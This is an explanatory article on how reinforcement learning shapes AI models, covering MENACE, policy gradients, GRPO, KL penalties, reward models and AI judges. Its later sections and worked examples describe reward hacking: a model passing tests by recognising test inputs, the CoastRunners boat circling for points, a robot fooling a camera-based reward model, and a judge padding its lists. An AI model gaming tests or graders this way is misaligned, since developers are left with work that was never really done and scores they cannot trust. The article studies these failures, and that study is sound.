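# Training by reward and penalty as a way of giving an AI system a goal

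## What does it mean to give an AI a goal by reward and penalty?

Training by reward and penalty, which researchers call reinforcement learning, improves a machine's behaviour by trial and error. The machine attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes behaviour that scored well more likely and behaviour that scored badly less likely. Engineers have long used the method on board games and robots, and AI companies now use it on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Part of its appeal is that a developer who can recognise a good result can reward it without having to write down how to do the task. People often describe this as giving the system a goal. Whether that description is accurate depends on what the scores do inside the machine, which is easiest to see in a very simple machine.

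### The matchbox machine

In the early 1960s Donald Michie, a British researcher with no ready access to a computer, built a learning machine out of matchboxes. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, and it played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), always moving first. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes a separate box for each position the machine could face, with rotations and mirror images sharing one. Michie counted 287 such positions, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Machine Learning Explained*, counts 304.

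Each box holds coloured beads, and each colour stands for a square the machine could take. The box for the empty board needs only three colours, because by symmetry the only distinct openings are a corner, a side and the centre. It starts with four beads of each colour. Boxes for the machine's second, third and fourth moves start with three, two and one beads per colour. To make a move, the operator finds the box that matches the board, shakes it and tilts it, and the colour of the bead that rolls to the front gives the move. The box stays open, with its bead set aside, until the game ends. The operator then returns each bead to its box with three more of the same colour after a win, or one more after a draw. After a loss, the operator does not return the beads.

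Chalkdust's *Menace*, an article by the student Oliver Child, contains a short sample game. MENACE opens at the top centre and the human takes the middle square. MENACE plays top left, which threatens a row, and the human blocks at the top right. The human now has two squares on a diagonal. MENACE draws a bead for the middle-left square, the human completes the diagonal at the bottom left, and the game is over. The operator confiscates three beads. With Michie's starting numbers, the chances of the same moves change like this:

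| MENACE's move | Chance before the game | Chance after this loss | Chance if it had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top centre | 4 in 12 (33%) | 3 in 11 (27%) | 7 in 15 (47%) |
| Top left | 3 in 12 (25%) | 2 in 11 (18%) | 6 in 15 (40%) |
| Middle left | 2 in 10 (20%) | 1 in 9 (11%) | 5 in 13 (38%) |

The update is crude because it is based on the result of the whole game. Only the last move was a blunder, since a nought at the bottom left would have blocked the diagonal and secured a draw, but the operator takes a bead from all three boxes. Michie softened this by putting fewer beads in the later boxes, so that adding or removing one bead changes the chance of a late move more than that of an early one. He reasoned that the more recent a choice was, the more it probably contributed to the outcome.

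Crude or not, it worked. Michie's first tournament against the machine ran to 220 games over two days, according to Gardner (1962), in *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play*. MENACE was drawing consistently after the twentieth game. Michie then tried unsound lines of play in the hope of trapping it, and gave up after losing eight games out of ten. (Brooks, who simulated the machine, never saw it do so well, and suspects that Michie had tutored it with carefully chosen games.)

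MENACE has no concept of three in a row, as Brooks points out, and no representation of a game, though an onlooker at the end of those two days might well have said that it was trying to win. Everything it has learned is in the bead counts. The person at the table decides when a game has ended and who won it, and tells the operator which of three things to do with the beads.

### From beads to language models

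MENACE illustrates most of the vocabulary. A *policy* is the rule that gives each possible output a probability in a given situation. MENACE's policy is the proportion of each colour in each box. An *attempt* is one complete try at the task, here one game. The *grader* is whatever scores the attempt, here the person who declares the result. The *reward* is the number the grader assigns, here +3, +1 or −1. A penalty is a negative reward.

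Michie soon refined the method in a computer version of the machine by judging each result against the average of past results, so that a draw earned a reward if the machine usually lost and a punishment if it usually won. Modern methods use the same kind of comparison. How much better or worse an attempt scored than the policy's average on that task is now called the *advantage*.

All of this applies to a language model, which is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The network takes in a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. So the situation is the text so far, and the network is the policy. An attempt is a whole answer or, for a model that operates software, all the commands from the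 request to the finished job. The grader may be a person who rates answers, a program that compares the final answer with a key, a suite of tests that runs the model's code, or another model.

The analogy fails in one important respect. Michie's boxes are separate, each "a kingdom unto itself" in Brooks's words, so what MENACE learns about completing a diagonal in one position leaves every other box unchanged. No one could build a box for every possible text, so a network uses the same adjustable numbers for all of them. An adjustment after one attempt therefore also changes the probabilities in situations that nobody has scored. This lets a language model learn something general from a limited set of tasks, but it also makes the model's policy much harder to inspect than MENACE's, whose beads a person could count in an afternoon.

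Language models also differ from MENACE in where they start. Michie filled his boxes evenly, so the untrained machine played at random. Developers of a language model first train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting *base model* can already continue a story, a proof or an argument in many styles. All training after that is *post-training*, and training by reward is one part of it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, assume that developers will build more capable systems in the same sequence, starting with prediction and then using reinforcement learning with a reward function derived from human judgements.

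Text prediction is a form of imitation. The data contains the right output at every step, which is the token that came next, and training raises its probability. Developers also use imitation in post-training, when they train the model on examples of good answers. To train MENACE this way, the operator would look up an expert's move in each position and add a bead of that colour, regardless of which bead the machine had drawn. Under Michie's rules, the operator can add beads only for moves the machine made, and a lost game doesn't show which other move would have been better. Imitation requires someone who can produce the right output, while reward requires only someone who can judge an output. Reward can therefore, in principle, take a system beyond what its teachers can do, but each judgement carries much less information than an example.

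### Where the idea came from

The principle is older than computers. In *Animal Intelligence*, the psychologist Edward Thorndike (1911) called it the law of effect: when satisfaction closely follows an animal's response to a situation, the response becomes more firmly connected with that situation and more likely to recur, and when discomfort follows, it becomes less likely. Thorndike wrote that a cat that gets out of its box a second after turning a button will soon form the habit, but one that has to wait five hundred seconds for the door to open will almost certainly never form it. Hearst, describing Thorndike's view, notes that the animals just became readier to make the response, without coming to expect anything or to associate the situation with the idea of satisfaction.

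Turing (1950) proposed to educate a machine in the same way, by building it so that a punishment signal made the events just before it less likely to recur and a reward signal made them more likely. These definitions, he noted, don't presuppose that the machine has feelings. He thought the method could only be part of an education, because rewards and punishments alone give the pupil no more information than the number applied. In his example, a child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing wanted a separate channel for instructions in language, which would greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed.

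Later researchers made a much bolder claim for reward. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton formulated in 2004 and which also appears in Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's unexamined assumptions. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. They proved that a reward for each step can express such a ranking if and only if it satisfies five conditions. Four of these are the standard axioms of rational choice under risk:

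- The ranking covers every pair of options.
- It contains no cycles.
- It does not change when the same third option is a possible outcome of both gambles.
- For any middling option, some gamble between a better and a worse one is exactly as good.

The fifth condition makes the value of a history break down step by step,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where t is a step placed in front of the history h, r(t) is the reward for that step, and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is the weight given to what follows. Some goals fail the test. A person who holds that justice and mercy cannot be compared at all, for example, has no ranking that covers every pair.

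The theorem concerns what rewards can express. It does not show whether a machine trained on a reward will end up with the developer's goal, even if that goal meets all five conditions and the developer writes the matching reward correctly.

### Three things called "the goal"

People use the word "goal" for at least three things here. The *intended goal* is what the developers want the system to pursue, in training and afterwards. "Goal" can also mean what the reward measures, which may not match the intended goal, or what the trained system actually pursues.

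The goal a designer has in mind and the goal the reward measures can differ even in a simple machine that learns with beads. Michie wanted MENACE to be a good player of noughts and crosses, but he rewarded it for its results in particular games against a particular opponent. Brooks found that the choice of opponent strongly affected what the machine learned. He trained simulated copies of MENACE for 4,000 games each, then tested them with learning switched off. A copy trained against a perfect player learned to draw with it every time, but won only 38% of its games and lost 14% against a fallible player that made a quarter of its moves at random. A copy trained against the fallible player won 56% of its games against that player and lost 2%. The rules offered three beads for a win in both cases, but nobody beats a perfect player, so the first copy never earned that reward in training. A copy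 trained against an opponent that played entirely at random beat that opponent 86% of the time, but lost 72% of its games to the perfect player. Child saw something similar and attributed it to luck, because a random opponent often fails to block, so poor moves end in wins and earn beads.

By one behavioural definition, a system pursues an outcome if it steers towards that outcome from varied starting points and changes course when something gets in the way. By this definition, the copy that always draws pursues a draw, but only within limits. In a position that never came up in training, the beads are still as Michie first laid them out, so the machine moves at random. Pursuit in this sense always has a limited range, and someone has to find out what that range is.

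The other way is to look inside the system. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, a program that learns one model of how its surroundings change and another of how much reward each state brings. Before acting, it generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the expected reward along the way. If the reward model has learned to pick out certain outcomes reliably, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals. MENACE has no goals in this sense because it doesn't predict where its moves will lead.

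So a system can meet one definition without meeting the other. MENACE steers towards a draw with no goal represented anywhere in it. A planner with a poor model of its surroundings could represent a definite goal but not steer towards any particular outcome. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the represented goal is the wrong one, a better model of the world makes matters worse, because the system then plans more competently towards that goal. Two planners with different goals will behave identically as long as the same actions serve both goals. Language models are harder to classify than MENACE or PlaNet. A single network has no separate component labelled as its reward model, though it could in principle learn to represent outcomes and plans in its adjustable numbers. Ngo and colleagues called the extent to which existing networks do so an important open question.

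Training by reward therefore raises two separate questions. How do scores shape a system, when all they do is make some outputs more likely and others less likely? And when the system then succeeds at its tasks, what can we infer about its goal? In 1950, Turing gave a reason to be cautious about that inference. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and thought that a great many solutions would probably do so. He also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil.

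## How does a reward change the model?

A training run repeats one short routine thousands of times. The model writes several answers to each task in a batch, and the grader scores every answer. A program turns the scores into advantages, then adjusts the network's numbers, called *weights*, so that answers with a positive advantage become slightly more likely and answers with a negative one slightly less likely. The changed model then answers the next batch. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 such steps, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, so the whole run scored about 5.3 million answers.

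An answer can run to thousands of tokens, but the grader often scores only the finished work. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual way to assign verifiable rewards, which an automatic check computes. Every token is an action. Each token gets a reward of 0 except the marker that ends the answer, which gets 1 if the answer is correct. The average reward is then the probability that the model answers correctly, and each training step aims to raise it.

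### The policy gradient

The adjustment goes back to a family of methods called REINFORCE, which Williams (1992) introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In present-day notation, the formula behind it is

∇J(θ) = E[ (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ].

- θ stands for all the network's weights together, and J(θ) for the average reward that the policy earns with those weights.
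- ∇, the gradient, lists how fast the quantity after it changes as each weight increases.
- x is the task, y is the answer that the model happened to produce, and π(y | x) is the probability of producing it.
- R is the reward for that answer, and b is a baseline, a typical reward to compare it with. R − b is the advantage.
- E means the average over the tasks and over the answers that the current model gives.

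A training step adds a small multiple of this gradient to the weights. This makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The derivation starts from the average reward for a given task, which is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward. An answer's reward doesn't depend on the model's weights, so only the probabilities need differentiating, and the gradient is the sum of R(y)·∇π(y | x). By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇π equals π·∇ log π. Substituting this turns the sum into an average of R(y)·∇ log π(y | x) over answers drawn from the model, which a program can estimate from a few samples. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) call this the log-derivative trick in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. The result uses the reward's value but not its derivative, so the grader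 can be a person or a test suite.

Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that increases the expected reward. Any single update may not, because it depends on which answers came up. The baseline can be any number that doesn't depend on the answer drawn. It doesn't change the average update, but a good choice makes individual updates much less erratic. Williams's analysis didn't show how to choose one, though in experiments a running average of recent rewards, much like the one Michie had used, could speed up learning greatly.

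### Three answers to one task

Suppose a developer asks a model to write a function and grades the result with a set of tests. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model has only three possible answers. One is wrong, one is correct, and the third passes the tests by a trick, such as recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs.

A network doesn't produce probabilities directly. It produces a score for each option, called a *logit*, and a fixed formula raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. If the three logits can move independently, the policy gradient for each one works out as the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average here is 0.40. One step of size 1, using the exact gradient, gives:

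| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 × (0 − 0.40) = −0.24 | 0.504 |
| Correct | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 × (1 − 0.40) = +0.18 | 0.383 |
| Trick | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 × (1 − 0.40) = +0.06 | 0.113 |

Training has raised the chance of passing the tests from 40% to about 50%, but it has also made the trick more likely. Both passing answers earned the same reward, and the correct one gained more only because it was more common to begin with. If the model had started with the trick at 0.30 and the correct answer at 0.10, the two rows would swap.

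This advantage of the more common answer grows with each step. After roughly sixty steps, the probability of the wrong answer has fallen to about 1%, while the correct answer is near 95% and the trick near 4%. If the trick starts out more common than the correct answer, the trick ends near 95% instead, even though the tests and rewards are the same.

Real training never has the exact gradient, since nobody can list all the answers a language model might give. It has samples. If the program draws a single answer and uses 0.40 as the baseline, the same step has three possible results:

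| Answer drawn | Chance | Wrong afterwards | Correct afterwards | Trick afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60% | 0.536 | 0.355 | 0.109 |
| Correct | 30% | 0.432 | 0.471 | 0.097 |
| Trick | 10% | 0.498 | 0.298 | 0.204 |

The changes in the logits, averaged over the three draws, match the exact step. But a single draw of the trick doubles its probability, and the correct answer's probability falls slightly, even though that answer would have received the same reward. Developers average over many answers to reduce this noise.

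The example leaves out the effect of shared weights. In a real network, reinforcing one answer also tends to make other answers more likely if the network represents them in a similar way.

### Comparing answers to the same question

The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a widely used method, trains a second network to predict the reward, and for language models that network is typically about as large as the model itself. DeepSeek's researchers proposed a cheaper way in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which they called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, σ, a measure of how much the scores vary:

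advantage = (reward − group average) / σ.

If the model makes eight attempts and two pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. If only one attempt passes, it gets +2.65. If seven pass, each pass gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. The advantage for a correct answer is seven times as large when it is the only one in the group as when it is one of seven.

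When all eight pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the group contributes nothing to the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves more generally that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the update from a group is σ times the difference between two directions. The first is the average direction that would make the passing answers more likely, and the second, which is subtracted from it, is the average direction that would make the failing answers more likely. With k passes among G attempts, σ is √(k(G − k)) / G, which is largest for an even split and zero when all the attempts pass or all fail.

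Groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails are common. If p is the model's chance of passing a task, the chance that all G attempts in a group have the same result is p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems for which another team had recorded how often the language model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 tries. With eight attempts per problem, about 44% of problems would yield no signal. With 64 attempts, 17% still would.

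Developers have responded with variants of the method. One, called DAPO, discards unanimous groups and draws replacements. Another, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by σ because dividing gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 toy problems, the quarter that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Dividing by σ can thus affect which tasks a model learns during a run of a given length.

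### Limiting each update

The policy gradient is accurate only for small changes to the model that produced the answers. Generating answers is expensive, however, so developers often make several updates from one batch, and after the first of them the batch no longer comes from the current model. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a simple safeguard. For every token, PPO computes the ratio ρ between its probability now and its probability when the model wrote the answer. It then maximises the average of

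min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where A is the advantage and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range.

For example, ε might be 0.2 and a token might have started with a probability of 0.30. If the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability improves the objective only up to a probability of 0.36. Beyond that, the clipped term is constant, so the gradient for this token is zero. If the advantage is negative, the gradient is zero below 0.24. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a token that has moved the wrong way still has a gradient. If the advantage is positive but changes made for other tokens have lowered this one's probability to 0.20, the unclipped term is smaller, and its gradient can raise the probability again.

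GRPO uses the same clipping. It limits how far one batch can usefully move a token, but the count starts again with the next batch, and thirteen successive increases of 20% multiply a probability by more than ten. (In the DeepSeekMath run, each batch served for a single update. All the ratios were then 1, and clipping had no effect.)

### The penalty for drifting

To limit the total change over a run, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The objective becomes

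average reward − β · KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / π₀) over the answers the current model gives. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the current model concentrates on answers that the starting model rarely gave.

The best possible policy for this objective has an exact formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero, under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant. Hence

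π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training to the optimum multiplies each starting probability by exp(R/β) and rescales. In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, the two passing answers are multiplied by e², about 7.4, and the wrong one by 1. Other values of β give other mixtures:

| β | Wrong | Correct | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
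| 2 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The correct answer remains exactly three times as likely as the trick in every row, because answers with the same reward get the same multiplier and so keep the ratio they had in the starting model. The penalty stops the more common answer from displacing the rarer one, which happened under the plain gradient. It also means that no choice of β lowers the trick's probability below its initial 10%.

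Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a rule for updating beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the evidence. They argue that the penalty is needed even with a perfect reward. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring outputs, and if there is only one, the model writes the same text every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces this narrowing to the aim of maximising expected reward, which a drift penalty only counteracts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason for the penalty when the grader is itself a trained model, which is that a policy that maximises only the grader's score may exploit the grader's errors.

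The formula describes an ideal result that actual training only approaches. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and GRPO optimise approximations to this objective. They also apply the penalty differently. PPO for language models usually subtracts it from the reward token by token, while GRPO puts it directly into the training objective. DeepSeekMath also tried an iterative version that makes the current model the new reference point at the start of each round, so drift can accumulate across rounds.

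β is set by trial and error. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports results for a small language model on several kinds of puzzle, with β between 0.001 and 0.3. On a planning task called PantryPlan, the strongest penalty preserved nearly all the variety in the starting model's solutions, and the model solved 83% of problems within eight tries. On a mathematical task, the same setting cut the success rate to 21%, compared with 82% for a method that rehearsed correct solutions found earlier in training.

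Many developers now use a very weak penalty, or none. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used no penalty on easier mathematics problems and a coefficient of 0.001 on harder ones. DeepSeekMath used 0.04. With a reward of 1 for passing, the formula gives a multiplier of e²⁵, about 72 billion, even at 0.04. GRPO scales rewards and penalties differently, so this is only a rough guide to real runs. But a penalty that weak would let a trick that the starting model almost never uses become common. Whether that happens depends mostly on whether the model ever comes across the trick in training.

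### One score for the whole attempt

The policy gradient treats an answer as a unit, but the model produces it token by token. The logarithm of the answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the update applies to each token separately. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. For example, the model may follow a false start for a page, then notice the mistake and solve the problem. If two of eight attempts pass, including this one, every token of the false start gets +1.73, the same as the tokens that solved the problem. A failed attempt in the same group gets −0.58 on every token, even if its reasoning was correct until a slip in the last line.

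The *credit assignment* problem is working out which actions led to a reward or penalty. Michie's operator faced it when taking a bead from all three boxes after a single blunder. Williams wrote that REINFORCE deals with it "by essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times", and found that learning from one reward per episode was especially slow.

The method works because it averages over many attempts. Suppose all eight attempts in a group open with the same sentence. The group's advantages add up to zero, so the pushes on that sentence cancel out (exactly, in versions that don't also divide by the length of the answer). The remaining pushes act on the differences between the attempts that passed and those that failed. Some of those differences are accidents. Suppose both successful attempts happened to restate the question first. Training on this group will then reinforce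 restating the question, while training on another group may do the opposite. Over many groups, only habits that go along with passing keep gaining. A habit can gain without causing success, as long as it keeps appearing in the attempts that pass.

DeepSeekMath also tested a more precise remedy, in which a second model scores every step of the reasoning. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. If three steps score +1, −2 and +0.5, tokens in the first step get −0.5, those in the second −1.5 and those in the third +0.5. The last step is no longer penalised for the bad one before it, although the first step, which was good, is still penalised for what followed. The second model must be able to judge unfinished reasoning, and its mistakes affect the trained model at every step.

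### Answers the model never tries

Williams's method finds better behaviour only through randomness in the learner's outputs, because the update itself doesn't generate new answers. The exact gradient for an answer's logit contains the answer's own probability as a factor, so an excellent solution with a probability of one in a million is reinforced almost not at all on average. In practice it isn't reinforced until it is sampled, which would happen in about one of every 15,600 groups of 64 attempts. Most specific long texts are far less likely than that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a language model usually gives every token some probability, but the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small.

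An answer the model never samples can still become more likely. In the table of single draws, the trick's probability rose from 0.100 to 0.109 when the model drew the wrong answer, because lowering that answer's probability left more for the other two. Shared weights can also raise the probability of an unsampled answer. The unsampled answer's own reward doesn't affect these increases, so a useless answer with the same probability and the same resemblance to the sampled ones would have gained equally.

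Chance can also end the search too early. Williams discusses a simple learner that has two actions, gets a reward of 0 or 1, and uses no baseline. Its average update always favours the better action, but there is always some probability that it will settle permanently on the worse one. After a lucky run of rewards for the worse action, the learner chooses that action more often and the better one less often, until it stops trying the better one.

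Developers therefore try to start with a model that already succeeds some of the time. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the growing practice of "mid-training", in which the model learns to predict text similar to the behaviour that developers plan to reward, so that enough early attempts succeed. More attempts per task also help. Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem the model solves half the time needs a group of 11 attempts to produce 95% of the signal available from a very large group, while one it solves 5% of the time needs 69.

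The same limit applies to cheating on a test, which training can't reward until the model tries it. A model may therefore show no cheating in training only because it didn't happen to try. With more attempts, it could find a trick that works, as could a more capable model, and the update would then reinforce that trick like any other passing answer.

### How much a score conveys

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. It carries less when the result is predictable, averaging 0.08 bits for a task that the model passes 1% of the time. Morris and colleagues point out that the model produces a great deal of text during training, but without the scores that text contains nothing useful for improving at the task. Eight attempts at a problem therefore yield at most eight bits. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) makes the same criticism about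 programming, where a failed test doesn't show where or why the program went wrong.

Thinking Machines calculated that a whole training run on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 answers each, supplies at most 320,000 bits (40 kilobytes), assuming one bit per answer. On the same assumption, R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers supply less than 700 kilobytes.

Such small amounts can still produce large improvements. Morris and colleagues froze all of the roughly seven billion weights in a version of the language model Qwen2.5 and used GRPO to train just 13 added numbers, which occupy 26 bytes. The model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers by imitation raised it to only 83%. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the scores, though few, reflect only success, while an example solution also includes incidental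 wording that the model must learn to predict. They add that Qwen models may already have been trained on similar problems, which could complicate the result.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* gives much the same explanation and concludes that a few relevant bits are enough when the required behaviour is close to what the starting model already does, but could not teach a model language from nothing. How far this holds for the abilities of trained models is a question for experiments. For the developer, the number of bits matters less than what they distinguish. In the three-answer example, a score separates the wrong answer from the other two, but it doesn't show whether a passing answer was the correct one or the trick, however many times the test is repeated.

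### What reaches the weights

If two companies train identical copies of a model on the same programming tasks, with the same tests, settings and random draws, the trained models will have identical weights. This is true even if one company wants software that works and uses the tests to check for it, while the other wants only to pass the tests. The update is calculated from the tasks, the model's answers, their probabilities and their scores, which are the same in both cases.

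No step in this procedure writes a goal into the network. A developer can state a goal in the prompt, but the prompt is part of the text that the model continues, and the update doesn't separately check whether the answer served that goal. In the standard setup, the model doesn't receive the reward as an input either. The training program uses the score to determine how much to raise or lower the probability of some tokens, then discards it. A network might still come to represent a goal, or even the reward itself, if doing so helped it produce answers that score well, but the formula doesn't specify which goal. The first company's wish for working software can affect the weights only through the tasks and settings the company chooses and the scores it gives to answers.

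## What do rewards and penalties measure, and what do they miss?

Most reward and penalty scores come from a formula the developer writes by hand, a model of human preferences, an AI judge that applies written criteria, or an automatic check such as a test suite.

### Hand-written scores

A hand-written score awards points for events that a program can count. It suits goals that consist of such events, like winning a board game. For most other goals, the developer has to pick a *proxy*, which is something countable that usually occurs when the goal is met.

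In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described what became a well-known failure of a proxy. They had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players try to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

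In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give the boat as an example of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended. They call a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward, which measures what people actually want.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom looks safer. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, each extra point on this proxy adds at least as much value as is lost by leaving the kitchen dirty, so a higher proxy score never means a worse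 result.

That safety disappears once the robot can choose its actions probabilistically, as a language model does. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. It averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. If it switches to always cleaning the attic and never cleaning the kitchen, the proxy rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The proof is short for an agent that can choose between whole plans by tossing a biased coin. Suppose the two rewards never conflict, meaning that no change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Then some plan is best by both rewards and some plan is worst by both, and varying the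 coin's bias between these two plans produces a scale that rises on both rewards. Any other policy matches one point on the scale by its proxy reward and one by its true reward. If those points differed, a coin toss with a bias halfway between them would score higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, which would be a conflict. So the points always coincide, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

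The theorem is strict, as its authors acknowledge. It shows that a harmful improvement exists among the possible policies, but training may never find it. They cite an experimental study by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments of this kind, the proxy and the true reward rise together for a long time before the true reward suddenly collapses.

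### Human comparisons

Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good summary or a tactful reply, but people can usually say which of two they prefer. Developers collect such choices and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model then scores the policy's answers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, set out the usual assumption about how scores relate to choices. For two single answers it is the Bradley–Terry model:

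P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to each actual choice, which here is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. A choice of A pushes the scores apart in proportion to 0.27, and a choice of B pushes them together in proportion to 0.73. If 73% of people really do choose A, those pushes balance and the gap stays at 1. If B also beats a third answer C 73% of the time, C's score settles at 0, and the model predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time.

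A reward model can capture judgements that nobody can put into words, but it reduces each one to a single score. If raters split evenly between answers A and B, the two get the same score, whether all the raters found them equally good or half thought A was dangerous and the other half thought B was. The score also doesn't record why raters chose an answer. If most of them prefer one because it sounds confident, it gets the same score it would have got for being right. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that learned to trick the reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it had to grasp.

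Marklund and colleagues identify a subtler error. People choose partly according to what they expect to happen next, so someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables and want to be healthy. The standard method would infer that they like vegetables. In the paper's simplest example, an agent reaches a valuable goal through an unpleasant intermediate step. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal has a reward of 100, the step has a reward of −1, and the agent spends 98 idle moments between visits. Repeating this cycle earns about 1 per moment. Now suppose the learned reward for the intermediate step is 5, because people were pleased to see the agent get there. Under the learned reward, staying at the step forever earns 5 per moment, while the full cycle still earns only about 1. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays at the step and earns a true reward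 of −1 per moment, the worst possible result. This failure depends on a goal that the agent can't revisit often and an intermediate step where it can stay indefinitely, so it won't arise everywhere.

### AI judges and automatic checks

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers also use language models as judges. The judge receives an answer and either written principles or a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A rubric for medical questions might award points for advising urgent care when the symptoms call for it and deduct points for an invented reference. These criteria refer to the meaning of an answer, which a hand-written formula can't do, and developers can revise them without collecting new ratings. But the score depends on how the judge applies the criteria, and a quality the rubric omits earns no points unless it helps the answer meet a criterion the rubric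 includes.

The judges are often trained by reward themselves and have the same weaknesses. *RightDiff* (2026) describes training a judge to pick the better of two answers and explain the differences between them. One version was rewarded only for picking the right winner. It earned about as much reward as a judge trained with an extra reward for pointing out the right differences, but over 200 training steps its explanations drifted away from those differences. When the extra reward had no limit on the number of differences, the judge listed too many in order to raise its score.

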